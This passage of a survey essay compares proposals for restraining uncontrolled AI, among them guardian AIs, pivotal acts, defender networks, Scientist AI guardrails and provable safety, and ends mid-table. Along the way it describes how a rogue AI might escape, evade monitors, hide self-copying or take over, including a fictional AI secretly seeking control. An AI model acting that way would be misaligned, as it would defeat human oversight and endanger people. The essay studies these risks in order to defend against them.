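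- a strong inhibition against changing those goals, and another against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food, water and housing
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand
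- a duty to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals

Some of these are less reassuring than they look. The nanny would hand its power to another AI, not back to people. An off-switch is a technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its goals, so the nanny might have to prevent one. The rule about majorities doesn't require the nanny to tell anyone its plans. It has to guess what people would say, and it can ignore a minority altogether.

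Goertzel also called the nanny's 200-year term somewhat arbitrary. He thought people could restart the nanny for another couple of centuries if they still didn't know how to launch a good Singularity by then. If they found out after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which he didn't mind because everyone would be having a pretty good time. (A duty to hand over *within* 200 years seems to allow an earlier handover, but he didn't rely on that.) A year later, in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) considered a nanny that might delay the Singularity or prevent it forever.

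His case rests on five premises. People can't stop technology from advancing. As it does, individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and money. Humans will become less able to monitor this and prevent disasters. A nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. The last premise, which he described as a value judgement, is that a permanent or very long limit on new technology is undesirable.

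Goertzel didn't like his own proposal. He described himself as a rebel who hates bosses and bureaucracies, and he agreed with critics who called the nanny odious. But he thought government was odious too, and that without it gangs of armed thugs would take over. He judged the nanny by whether it was better than the alternatives, even if it was far from safe. He answered only "Oops" when he imagined somebody asking what would happen if people found a fatal flaw just after switching it on, when they could no longer undo the mistake.

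That answer undermines the comparison with government. People put up with governments partly because they can vote them out or, at worst, overthrow them. The nanny's robots and surveillance would prevent both.

His reply to Omohundro has a similar weakness. He said the argument about power-seeking applied to an AI competing with others of about the same strength, whereas the nanny would have no equals. But one of the nanny's goals would be to keep any equal from emerging for 200 years. It would need to stay ahead whenever technology improved outside its control, so it would have a reason to gather power even without anything like greed.

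In 2011, Goertzel expected the first advanced AI to have explicit goals that its designers had written in. He also granted that turning an AI into a nanny might be much harder if its designers understood its inner workings poorly. This concession matters more now because today's strongest systems are large neural networks trained on data, and nobody can write a list of duties directly into them.

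### One decisive act

Other people favour the pivotal act that Herd discusses, using the first AGI to stop anyone else from building one. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had heard the same argument for this from dozens of people, and Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, laid it out in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build an AGI makes a safe one but lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI in the end.
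3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the hardware that the other groups depend on.

The group could hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or release tiny robots that find and wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anybody. It could also flood the media with campaigns to get its competitors shut down by law, or demonstrate its abilities and threaten them.

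Critch accepts the first two steps, except that he would say the *world* lets other projects continue. He rejects the third because the group doesn't have to do everything itself. Well before the group has an AGI, it will probably have developed other capabilities that influential outsiders hadn't believed were possible. It can show these to the outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

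He also thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm years before anyone could carry it out. The group has to hire people who are willing to take on the rest of the world, and other institutions won't want to work with them. As the team grows, its members start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. Competitors hear about the plan from former members and fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. This could make an unsafe AGI more likely, which is what the plan was supposed to prevent.

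Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of quickly destroying computer hardware, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, for emergencies in which an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build and use these tools.

The best reply, from a commenter, was that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Most people who favour pivotal acts would gladly leave the job to the United Nations if they thought anyone could persuade it to care. So the disagreement is largely about whether evidence will persuade governments to act in time, and neither side can prove its forecast. Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement wouldn't need anyone's agreement, and a person who already ruled the world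 could do without the AI. Real groups fall short of both extremes, so any realistic plan will need some of each ability.

Critch later suggested in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many people and institutions could bring about the change through separate acts. This requires more coordination but involves less extreme risk. According to a commenter's paraphrase under Critch's post, Yudkowsky disagreed and thought that Critch's own example, an "AI immune system", also included things the public would currently find unacceptable.

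A defence of pivotal acts in *Pivotal acts means something specific* argues that the lack of past examples is a weak objection, since nothing like AGI has existed before. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Critch's objection, which is about how rivals and employees would behave.

In principle, a pivotal act gives an AI enormous power only briefly, but it is hard to see how the AI's power could end after one act. Companies can replace destroyed chips and rebuild factories, so the AI would have to strike again each time or, as Herd expected, keep watching for new rivals. An AI that does this indefinitely is a guardian, even if its makers didn't originally intend it to be one.

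### Guardians with one job

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark describes in his book *Life 3.0*. In one, a benevolent dictator AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. In another, a *gatekeeper* AI's only job is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence.

The gatekeeper would have to track advanced computing hardware and the people who know how to use it. It would also have to watch ordinary computers if a small team could make a breakthrough on them. There would be no obvious point at which it could stop, because somebody could try again for as long as people have computers. Many dangers would also remain because the gatekeeper's job is narrow. It would do nothing about an uncontrolled agent that empties bank accounts or breaks into a hospital's network if that agent was well short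 of superintelligence.

According to Innovation Vista's summary of the book, the world might also end up without a superintelligence if people deliberately forget the technology, have no incentive to build it, or live under a human surveillance state that forbids it. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes something close to the surveillance state. He assumes that nobody will make self-improving superintelligence safe, but thinks only a powerful AI could stop other people from building one, so AI must "exist and non-exist simultaneously". To get around this contradiction, he proposes using *narrow AI*, which does particular tasks very well but has no general intelligence. Its power comes from large amounts of data and from the state that owns it.

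The plan has four steps:

1. A nuclear superpower's intelligence service uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and knows that it has done so.
2. It uses this advantage to take over the world.
3. It sets up a worldwide *AI police* to watch for unauthorised AI research, biological dangers and other global risks.
4. It bans advanced AI research, or lets it advance slowly along some safe path.

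Turchin cites the Allied machine that broke the Enigma code in the Second World War as an example of an advantage that its owner could recognise. The Allies could tell they were ahead because the Germans would have switched to harder codes if they had been able to break codes as well. Turchin names the US National Security Agency and the Chinese government as the most likely places for such a project, and he thinks any advantage might last no more than a year.

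The AI police would put monitoring tools into every research centre capable of building dangerous AI and would look for early signs of trouble elsewhere. Turchin compares this with New Orleans, where Palantir's software identified potential criminals from their activity on social networks so that the authorities could watch them more closely. His police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots, though he worries that such a system would miss problems at its own centre.

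Turchin presents the plan as what a hypothetical "rational" agent would do and says he doesn't recommend it. He also warns that a state that misjudged its advantage could start a world war by attempting a takeover. A successful takeover could produce a permanent totalitarian government, or a corrupt one that served its officials' private interests. Whoever took over might be pursuing nationalist goals and not care much about AI safety.

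The AI in this design is narrow, but the police watch the whole world, and the people who run them have conquered it. *First human upload as AI Nanny*, a companion paper, looks for ways to keep people inside the guardian, such as running a copy of a human mind on a computer, but judges an intelligence agency with narrow AI to be the most probable of these. Turchin also counted on narrow AI advancing while AGI lagged behind. General-purpose models have since taken the lead, so a state that followed his plan would now have less time.

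A guardian could also cap the power of other AI systems and otherwise leave them alone. An AI assistant could then help its owner plan a holiday but not world domination. To keep the guardian from becoming heavy-handed, its developers could penalise it in training for using more power than it needed. This approach would require an aligned guardian. The first organisation with a very powerful AI would also have to want to use it this way, even though it could use it to get rich or to rule.

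The cap itself would be hard to enforce. Suppose no system may hold more than 1% of the world's computing power. Sixty systems with 0.9% each are all within the limit, but if they act together they control 54%. The *power-capping policeman* would therefore have to watch how systems cooperate, as well as how big each one is. Power can also take forms that are harder to measure than computing power, such as money, secrets or influence over a government. (The guardian is above the limit itself, of course. A team of smaller AI systems might do the policing instead, which would make it a defender network.)

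| Design | What it may do | What it must be able to see | When its power ends | What remains of other AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sysop | Block any abuse of one being by another | The whole solar system | No set date, though it could decide to step back | They run under its rules |
| AI Nanny | Run robots and infrastructure, fight disease and scarcity, stop dangerous technologies | Online and physical activity worldwide | Within 200 years in the 2011 version, perhaps never in the 2012 one | Those that don't threaten its work |
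| Pivotal act | Wreck or disable rival AGI projects | Where rivals keep their hardware and data | After the act, unless rivals can rebuild | Weaker systems whose hardware survives |
| Gatekeeper | Stop anyone from building another superintelligence | Advanced hardware and AI research, perhaps all computers | No natural end | Everything short of superintelligence |
| Narrow AI police | Stop unauthorised AI research and other global risks | Every capable research centre, and possibly everyone | Perhaps never, since the takeover has no end date | Narrow systems that the rulers permit |
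| Power-capping policeman | Cut back any system that grows too powerful | The power of every system, and which ones cooperate | No set date | All of them, below the limit |

Giving a guardian fewer powers doesn't reliably reduce the surveillance it needs. The power-capping policeman forbids the least, but it needs to know about nearly every AI system in the world. A gatekeeper might need only a register of large data centres, if a superintelligence can only be built in one.

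### Does a narrower guardian avoid the hard part?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised the main technical objection to the AI Nanny in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They suggested that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that arise in programming a Friendly AI. If they are right, a nanny would give researchers little extra time to work out how to build a Friendly AI, because they would nearly know how by the time they could build a safe nanny.

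Goertzel had already given a partial answer. The problem he found most daunting was how to make an AI keep its goals while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent. The nanny is not allowed to change itself much, so its designers can leave that problem for later. This makes the nanny easier to build, but it postpones only one of the problems.

The nanny must still understand its instructions the way people meant them. It has to know, for example, when a death is involuntary and what a majority would oppose if they knew about it. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that a machine told to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains to make them easy to please. The nanny could similarly get round its rule about majorities by changing what the majority objects to. Its duty to be open-minded would not guarantee that this doesn't happen, as Goertzel himself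 admitted, because the nanny might misinterpret that duty too.

A gatekeeper's single goal is easier to state than the nanny's list of goals. But one sure way to prevent another superintelligence is to get rid of everyone who could build it, or of all their computers. To rule this out, the designers would have to tell the gatekeeper what else people care about, and that list would soon be as long as the nanny's. If the gatekeeper is itself superintelligent, a mistake in the list could be fatal. The power-capping policeman has the same problem, and its penalty for heavy-handedness must also be set correctly. The policeman may crush harmless systems if the penalty is too small, or hesitate until a dangerous system is too strong to stop if it is too large.

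Turchin agrees with Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection to superintelligent nannies and cites it as a reason to use narrow AI. His police avoid much of the objection because software that searches for illegal data centres doesn't need to understand what makes a life worth living. The officials who use it make those judgements. That turns a technical problem into a political one, but the technical problem may soon return. As Turchin says, a world government that refuses to build more advanced AI may fail to foresee new dangers, but if it does build such an AI, it has to control it.

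The designs that work by prevention (the gatekeeper, the narrow AI police and the pivotal act) all depend on acting before anybody else has a superintelligence. They would come too late for one that had already escaped, or for a model so capable and so widely copied that nobody could find every copy. The uncontrolled agents that exist today are far weaker, and narrow software could provide much of the defense against them without anybody having to take over the world first. People would need a guardian with power over everything only if the uncontrolled agents became much stronger, and by then its makers would have to solve, on the first attempt, the problems that Muehlhauser and Salamon describe.

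## Several defenders, or defences without a guardian

If a single guardian went wrong, nobody would be strong enough to stop it. Some writers therefore want to divide the defender's job among several AI systems that can stop one another. Others would rather put the effort into vaccines, secure software and similar protections, so that no AI has to be in charge of the rest.

### Bengio's network of labs

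Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposed a defender network as a "Plan B" in case regulation isn't enough. Some countries will have weak rules, companies and militaries may cut corners, and criminals will ignore the rules altogether. He imagined armies of AI trolls that study the people they want to persuade, and millions of computer viruses coordinated in ways no human team could manage. He thought it logical to get help that is smarter than humans against an enemy that is also smarter than humans.

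The network would work like this:

- Several democracies would each host research labs. The labs would be non-profit and independent of any government, although governments would pay for most of the work.
- The labs would have a single mission, the safe defence of humanity against rogue AIs. Their rules would forbid them from using AI to gain military or economic dominance.
- They would keep their defensive methods secret from outsiders but share them with one another. The same would go for any discovery that made AI more capable, except that they would pass on safe and useful applications, for example in medicine.
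- A multilateral umbrella organisation would coordinate the labs, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. It would also work with a global body that sets standards for every country, including the undemocratic ones.

Bengio wanted non-profit labs because a company might hide an important discovery from the other labs, and its investors would push for market share. An AI that can't act by itself, for instance, is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. Governments have conflicts of interest too, since they might turn the technology against other countries or their political opponents. He wanted them to negotiate the funding jointly so that no single government could set the terms. He preferred democracies because dictators, though they can act quickly, tend to be too sure of their own interpretation of events. He wanted more than one democracy involved in case one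 of them stopped being democratic.

Bengio's main reason for having several labs is that one of them might fail. If a lab far ahead of the others lost control of its AI, that AI could become the dominant power on the planet. If the labs had shared their discoveries, though, he expected it to face several well-behaved AIs that were at least as powerful. Likewise, if one of the democracies fell to a dictator, the other countries would have comparable AI.

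### What else the labs would share

This argument assumes that the other labs' AIs are still good, and sharing alignment methods makes that less certain. Suppose five labs each use a method with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would turn their AI against people. The chance that all five AIs go bad is 1 in 100,000 if the flaws are independent, but 1 in 10 if the labs all use the same method. Even if the methods have only one component in common, with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all five fail together is about 1%, a thousand times higher than with fully separate methods.

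Bengio wanted the labs to pursue different approaches because he thought research thrives that way. But a lab that sees another lab's better method will usually adopt it, and his plan has no rule to prevent this. The umbrella organisation could require some labs to build their models separately and share only warnings and test results. This would keep the methods different, but some labs would probably fall behind, so the good AIs might no longer be as capable as the rogue one.

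Secrecy has a similar weakness. Bengio wanted to keep the methods off the internet because a rogue AI could read them and plan around them. However, an AI that goes rogue inside one of the labs may already know its own lab's defences and everything the other labs have shared. Each new lab also gives spies another place to steal the methods. If each lab has a 5% chance of a leak in any year, ten labs have a 40% chance of at least one.

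The plan also assumed that rogue AIs would probably come from published research, in which case secret research could keep the defenders ahead. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which has its own unpublished research and far more computing power than a typical non-profit. To stay ahead of systems like these, the network would need a budget similar to that of the largest AI companies.

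### A predictor with no goals

Bengio acknowledged in his 2023 essay that nobody knew how to build an AI that was guaranteed to be safe, so a defender might itself become a rogue AI. He has since worked mostly on this problem. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed using AIs that don't pursue goals to monitor those that do. In June 2025, he launched a non-profit called LawZero to build what he calls *Scientist AI*, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

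Today's models learn by imitating human writing and then by earning approval for their answers. Bengio thinks both steps can give a model goals that nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown. A Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would separate "someone said X" from "X is true", so that it explains what people say without automatically treating it as true. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an April 2026 interview, for example, that if many people say the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they have a false belief.

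The system could then act as a guardrail. Suppose an agent is about to delete a hospital's backup files. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that this would cause harm, and if the estimate is too high, the guardrail blocks the deletion. The Scientist AI doesn't need a goal of its own to make this estimate.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises a paper that makes the mathematical case for the design. Training rewards the system only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, never for the effects of its answers on the world. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Nothing in the training pushes it towards this, and inaccurate probabilities, which such a plan would need, are penalised. Under the paper's conditions, the chance that training produces a dangerous system is therefore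 extremely small.

LawZero describes this as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and has proposed experiments to test them. The case covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

The gap about agents matters because Bengio now wants to build an agent. He told Wiblin that people could ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal safely, and use the answers to choose what to do. The same model would then serve as both the agent and its guardrail. According to Wiblin's summary, this removes the danger that an agent learns to trick a separately trained guardrail. It also creates a single point of failure, since a model that wrongly predicts that an action is harmless will both propose and approve it.

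A guardrail only restrains agents whose operators install it, and criminals have no reason to do so. Bengio himself says somebody could remove the guardrail or tell an AI to fend for itself. Scientist AI could therefore reduce the number of uncontrolled systems, but people would still need the defence he proposed in 2023 to guard against the rest.

His view of the politics has shifted as well. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) named three catastrophic risks: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. In April 2026 he told Wiblin that a dictatorship built with AI was probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he now saw a way to avoid losing control. He wanted a coalition of countries, democratic ones at first, that would develop advanced AI safely, share the benefits and promise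 never to use it to dominate anyone. Unlike the labs in his earlier plan, which were independent of governments, this coalition would consist of governments, so its promises would have to restrain states that might want to break them.

Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks* that Bengio has become more optimistic "by a big margin", though Bengio admits that few people who work on catastrophic risk agree with him. He also worries that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination", and LawZero has appointed a board that includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari to help prevent this. By the time of the Wiblin interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions. LawZero is well designed and has a good board, but it is still a single lab and far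 from a network of equals.

### AI systems that police one another

In Bengio's network, people would run each of the defenders. Other proposals rely more on AI systems to restrain one another. Turchin, who proposed the narrow AI police, described one with David Denkenberger and Brian Patrick Green in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019). They note that making one AI safe does nothing about dangerous AI built elsewhere, and they give four ways to make every AI on Earth safe. People could ban advanced AI, use the first superintelligence to prevent any others, make humans part of the AI, or create a "net of AIs as AI police". In this net, many AIs would develop together and keep a balance, so that they could stop any one of them from taking over the world.

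A forum post, *Environments for killing AIs*, describes a similar idea more concretely. In its scenario, several AIs live on the internet and improve themselves, but have agreed to do so more slowly than they could. If one breaks the agreement, the others gang up on it. The post's author thinks it may be impossible to kill a rogue AI on today's internet, and wants to change the environment to make this possible.

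The defenders would have to act quickly. Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs, and one secretly starts doubling its strength every week while the others keep to the agreement. After three weeks it is eight times as strong as any of them, and by day 23 it is stronger than the other nine combined. If the others take two weeks to notice and another week to agree on a response, they barely have the advantage when the fight begins. Each of them also has a reason to stay out of the fight, because fighting would weaken it relative to any that didn't join.

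In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will favour selfish AIs that are good at gaining influence, because developers keep and copy whatever succeeds. He considers a more formal coalition of AIs, an *AI Leviathan*, that could remove the advantage of selfishness by penalising defectors. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought people could escape a war of all against all by submitting to a ruler strong enough to punish them.

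The penalty has to be large if the coalition misses some of the cheating. If an AI gains 10 units by cheating, keeps them even when caught, and gets caught half the time, the penalty must be more than 20 units. That may deter ordinary cheating, but no penalty will deter an AI that expects to outgrow the coalition before anybody notices.

The coalition may also leave humans out. An AI has a selfish reason to cooperate with anyone who can help or hurt it, but as AI systems improve, people will be less able to do either. The members could punish theft from one another and ignore theft from people, as in the partition of Poland. By Hendrycks's own argument, competition makes this more likely, since a member that spends resources protecting people may fall behind one that doesn't. To prevent this, people would have to get a ban on harming humans into the coalition's rules and also control something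 its members need, such as the supply of chips. This would work only until the AIs could make their own chips.

A coalition that always acted together would be close to a single guardian. If it could overpower everyone else, it might count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Power stays divided only if the members can refuse to act, but a coalition whose members often refuse would do little to deter defectors.

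### Protecting the targets

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants protections that don't depend on any coalition staying friendly. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called for *defensive acceleration*, or *d/acc*, speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on keeping power decentralised. He prefers tools that many people can use themselves to an authority that decides who is dangerous. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics, secure software and tools that help people judge whether online claims are true.

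Buterin used this approach in 2025 to answer *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI wins people's trust and later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objected that the scenario's leading AI becomes far more capable while everyone else's defences hardly improve. A world with such advanced technology could also have air filters, virus detectors and rapidly produced vaccines nearly everywhere. He concluded that people should spread defensive abilities widely, and that his argument weakens the case for helping one well-meaning group get far ahead.

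This is a good objection to the scenario's ending, but by then people have handed much of the economy to the AI. If the same AI designs the filters and detectors, it may design them to fail when they are needed. Buterin's defences therefore need makers who are independent of the AI, and people have to install them in time. A developer can release a more capable model within months, whereas replacing the ventilation in a country's schools and hospitals could take many years.

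If such defences did work, they would solve more problems than alignment does. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, argues that if people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, they would be safe both from an unaligned one and from one that faithfully served a criminal, a rogue state or a company trying to take over. Even open-source AI would no longer threaten human survival. Aligning an AI with its owner doesn't protect people from an owner who wants to do harm. The post also mentions a RAND paper that is optimistic about designing practical safeguards for American infrastructure against a future superintelligence, though the post itself calls hardening difficult.

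Eric Drexler went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), claiming that a well-prepared world need not be vulnerable to a takeover by superintelligent agents, even unaligned ones. His argument depends on building the defences first. He pictured advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a particular job, such as designing a part, testing software or looking for intruders. People could use very capable services to strengthen their security without building an agent that pursues long-term goals of its own. If somebody later built an unaligned superintelligent agent, it would face defences designed with the same level of intelligence and backed by far more resources.

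AI companies haven't followed this order and are already building general-purpose agents. Goldman recounts that Bengio told an audience at Davos in 2025 that this was where companies "can make the fast buck". Drexler's services could still do much of the defensive work, but they would have to do it while agents are spreading. His claim gives a reason to think that a superintelligence wouldn't automatically win, but it depends heavily on somebody paying for the preparation.

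### Limits that don't depend on trust

A computer can also protect people by making some actions impossible for the programs that run on it. Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann made secure computing the basis of their approach in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017). They wanted to avoid the dangers of centralised solutions and argued that decentralised ones can't succeed unless people can trust their computers.

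One way to do this is to give each program as little power as possible. On many computers, a game can read most of the files its user can, so an attacker who takes over the game may also get the user's tax returns. In a system based on *object capabilities*, a program can use only the things it has a key for, so the attacker would get the saved games and little else. An uncontrolled AI would have to break into every program separately, which would slow it down and give people more chances to notice it.

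This approach doesn't require any AI to judge which other AIs are dangerous, and it protects people from human criminals too. Its main drawback is that people would have to replace or isolate the huge amount of existing software that works differently. It also can't stop people from undoing most of the protection by giving an assistant access to their email, bank account and work files for convenience.

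Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want stronger guarantees. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose building AI systems, and the machines around them, so that they provably meet requirements written by people. The approach relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. It takes some work to discover that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but anyone can check it by multiplying. Similarly, a powerful AI that nobody trusts could write a program along with a proof that the program obeys a certain rule. However clever the AI is, it can't produce a valid proof of something false. A small, simple checker would verify the proof, and the computer would refuse to run the program if the check failed.

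A machine that makes DNA to order shows both the strength and the limits of this idea. A proof could guarantee that the machine's software never prints a sequence from a list of known dangerous viruses, but not that a new sequence is harmless, because nobody has an exact mathematical description of how the human body will react to it. The proof also covers only the system as described, so if it assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine, the guarantee no longer applies once a technician alters the hardware.

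Somebody must also make sure that the dangerous machines have these protections. If one factory sells DNA machines without the checker, attackers will buy from it. Governments would have to inspect factories and control sales, as they now do with plutonium. This takes much less power than a guardian needs, but it still requires governments to cooperate.

### After an uncontrolled AI has spread

Most of these defences take years to build. In the RAND study where he considers sending a hunter AI after a rogue one, Vermeer looked for what the United States could do without them. He assumed that a rogue AI threatened a catastrophe and had spread around the world, or was about to, and he sought technical measures with global reach that the country could carry out alone and at short notice.

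The crudest option was to set off nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, partly because ordinary buildings give some shielding and large computing facilities may give more. The pulses could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to keep fighting, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

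Vermeer also considered shutting down the internet. The internet has so many alternative routes, including private ones, that a capable AI might keep communicating over the routes that remained. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

The third option was specialised AI tools. Besides the hunter, Vermeer discussed *digital vermin*, programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. More seriously, the hunter must be strong enough to defeat an adaptable enemy and still remain under human control. Vermeer thinks these requirements may be incompatible, because the safeguards that keep the hunter obedient could also make it too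 weak to win.

On the other hand, the hunter might have far more computing power. A rogue AI may have to steal its resources from many separate devices, while its opponents can give the hunter entire data centres. Vermeer thinks this could be enough to make up for the safeguards, if an AI's strength depends on computing power. The advantage would shrink if the rogue AI had taken over large data centres, or if data centre owners unknowingly kept renting it machines.

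Vermeer thought none of the three options was likely to be reliable. He considered the AI tools relatively more promising, but still highly speculative. He also discussed combining the measures, for example by using AI tools to remove the rogue AI and then restricting the internet to stop it from spreading again, but warned that even this might fail.

These conclusions apply to the emergency he chose to study. He left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He also considered only a single country acting at short notice, which rules out some of the best possibilities. If governments had already made plans together, each could act quickly within its own territory and do much less damage to everyone else. No single AI or government would then need to be able to reach every computer in the world.

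Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building kill switches for dangerous AI systems, but that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A company's switch may not reach copies that run on somebody else's machines. To stop those copies quickly, the machines' owners would need to agree in advance on who may order a shutdown and how to verify the order.

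## How strong must the defence be?

Vermeer's hunter would have a single enemy, whereas a permanent defender would face attacks from many systems over many years, and one mistake might be enough to kill a lot of people. Judging whether the defender is strong enough therefore means deciding what failure rate is acceptable.

### A thousand attempts

Suppose uncontrolled AI systems make N independent attempts at something terrible, and the defender stops each one with probability b. The chance that it stops all of them is b to the power N. If b is 0.999, the defender fails once in 1,000 attempts on average, and it has only a 37% chance of stopping every one of 1,000 attempts. To keep the risk of any success under 1% over those 1,000 attempts, the defender must have a failure rate of no more than about one in 100,000.

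This assumes that every success is a disaster, which is too pessimistic. A hospital that loses its files to an attack can often restore them from a backup. Suppose that only one success in 100 causes irreversible harm. At b = 0.999, the risk of irreversible harm is then about 1%, compared with a 63% risk of at least one success.

| Share of attempts the defender stops | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds | Chance of an irreversible success, if 1 in 100 successes is irreversible |
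| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Almost certain | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 99.999% | 1% | 0.01% |

When the risk of an irreversible attack is small, it is roughly N × (1 − b) × q, where N is the number of attempts, b is the chance that the defender blocks each one, and q is the share of successful attacks that are irreversible. Halving any of the three factors halves the risk. A government that can't get a more reliable defender could therefore try to reduce the number of attempts, for example by keeping dangerous models away from criminals, or pay for backups and spare parts so that more damage can be reversed. Cutting q by a factor of 100 reduces the risk as much as cutting the defender's failure rate by the same factor, and it may well be easier.

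The result depends heavily on N, which nobody knows. If there are 1,000 attempts every year, a risk of 1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a decade. Many of the attempts might be weak, though. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 post by Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, describes "blitz" attacks by AI systems that aren't yet strong enough to expect to win. A system that expects its developer to replace it within months might gamble on a small chance of success. Such attacks would be easier to stop than the average attempt, and people would learn from them that worse could follow.

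The risk also depends on whether the attempts are independent. If all 1,000 use the same trick, they succeed or fail together, so at b = 0.999 there is only a 0.1% chance that any succeed, but in that case all 1,000 do. Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, so b may fall over time unless the defender learns at least as fast.

Combining several imperfect defences can produce a high b. Three layers that each stop 90% of attempts together let through one in 1,000 if they fail independently. But if one attempt in 100 can beat every layer because they share a weakness, adding more of the same layers will never bring the failure rate below 1%.

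A defender that is itself an AI may struggle to reach these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that various techniques make AI systems fail less often, but that no combination of them yet ensures enough reliability for critical uses. Models have improved since the report came out in February, but one failure in 100,000 is a very demanding standard for a system whose opponents are looking for its mistakes.

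It would also be hard to show that a defender meets the standard. A tester would need about 300,000 attacks without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. The test attacks would have to resemble the real ones, which may come from systems that don't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are in a test, so a defender might behave differently once it has real power.

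A defender also can't block everything suspicious. Suppose the 1,000 attempts are hidden among 100 million harmless actions. If the defender blocks 0.1% of the harmless actions, it stops 100,000 of them, or 100 for every attempted attack. Its owners would probably then tell it to be less strict, which would lower b.

### A single sufficient win

Barten and Martin think that even several good layers of defence can fail because of what they call the *single domain theorem*. Attackers who can win in one domain defeat the whole defence if winning there is enough for a takeover. For example, a defender might protect every computer in the world perfectly and still lose to a deadly biological virus.

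If any one kind of attack is sufficient for an AI to succeed, a defence is only as strong as its weakest part, and averaging its effectiveness across attacks is misleading. If a defence is 99% effective against hacking and 50% effective against biological attack, an AI that can choose between them will choose the biological attack, so the defence is 50% effective against that AI, not about 75%. Layers of defence help only if they stand in the way of the same attack.

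The theorem doesn't establish which wins are sufficient. In the post's example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades a human to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again. The AI must succeed at hacking, persuasion and physical force, and the defenders can stop it at any point. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack works about 6% of the time. The attackers' advantage is that they can choose from many such routes and try again.

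The post also describes a hypothetical AI called LogiCore-7 that runs a logistics network and secretly seeks more control over it. The developer's alignment tests don't detect this. Later, a security system detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor finds that LogiCore-7 is using too much computing power to copy itself. People combine the two warnings and isolate its servers in time. Barten and Martin chose the outcome of this fictional example, in which the layers work because they all cover the same takeover attempt.

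They also estimated who has the advantage in each domain, but they call these estimates speculative. Barten acknowledged in the comments that AI helped write parts of the post. The table is more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence about who would win.

| Domain | Estimated advantage now | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders | What could decide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
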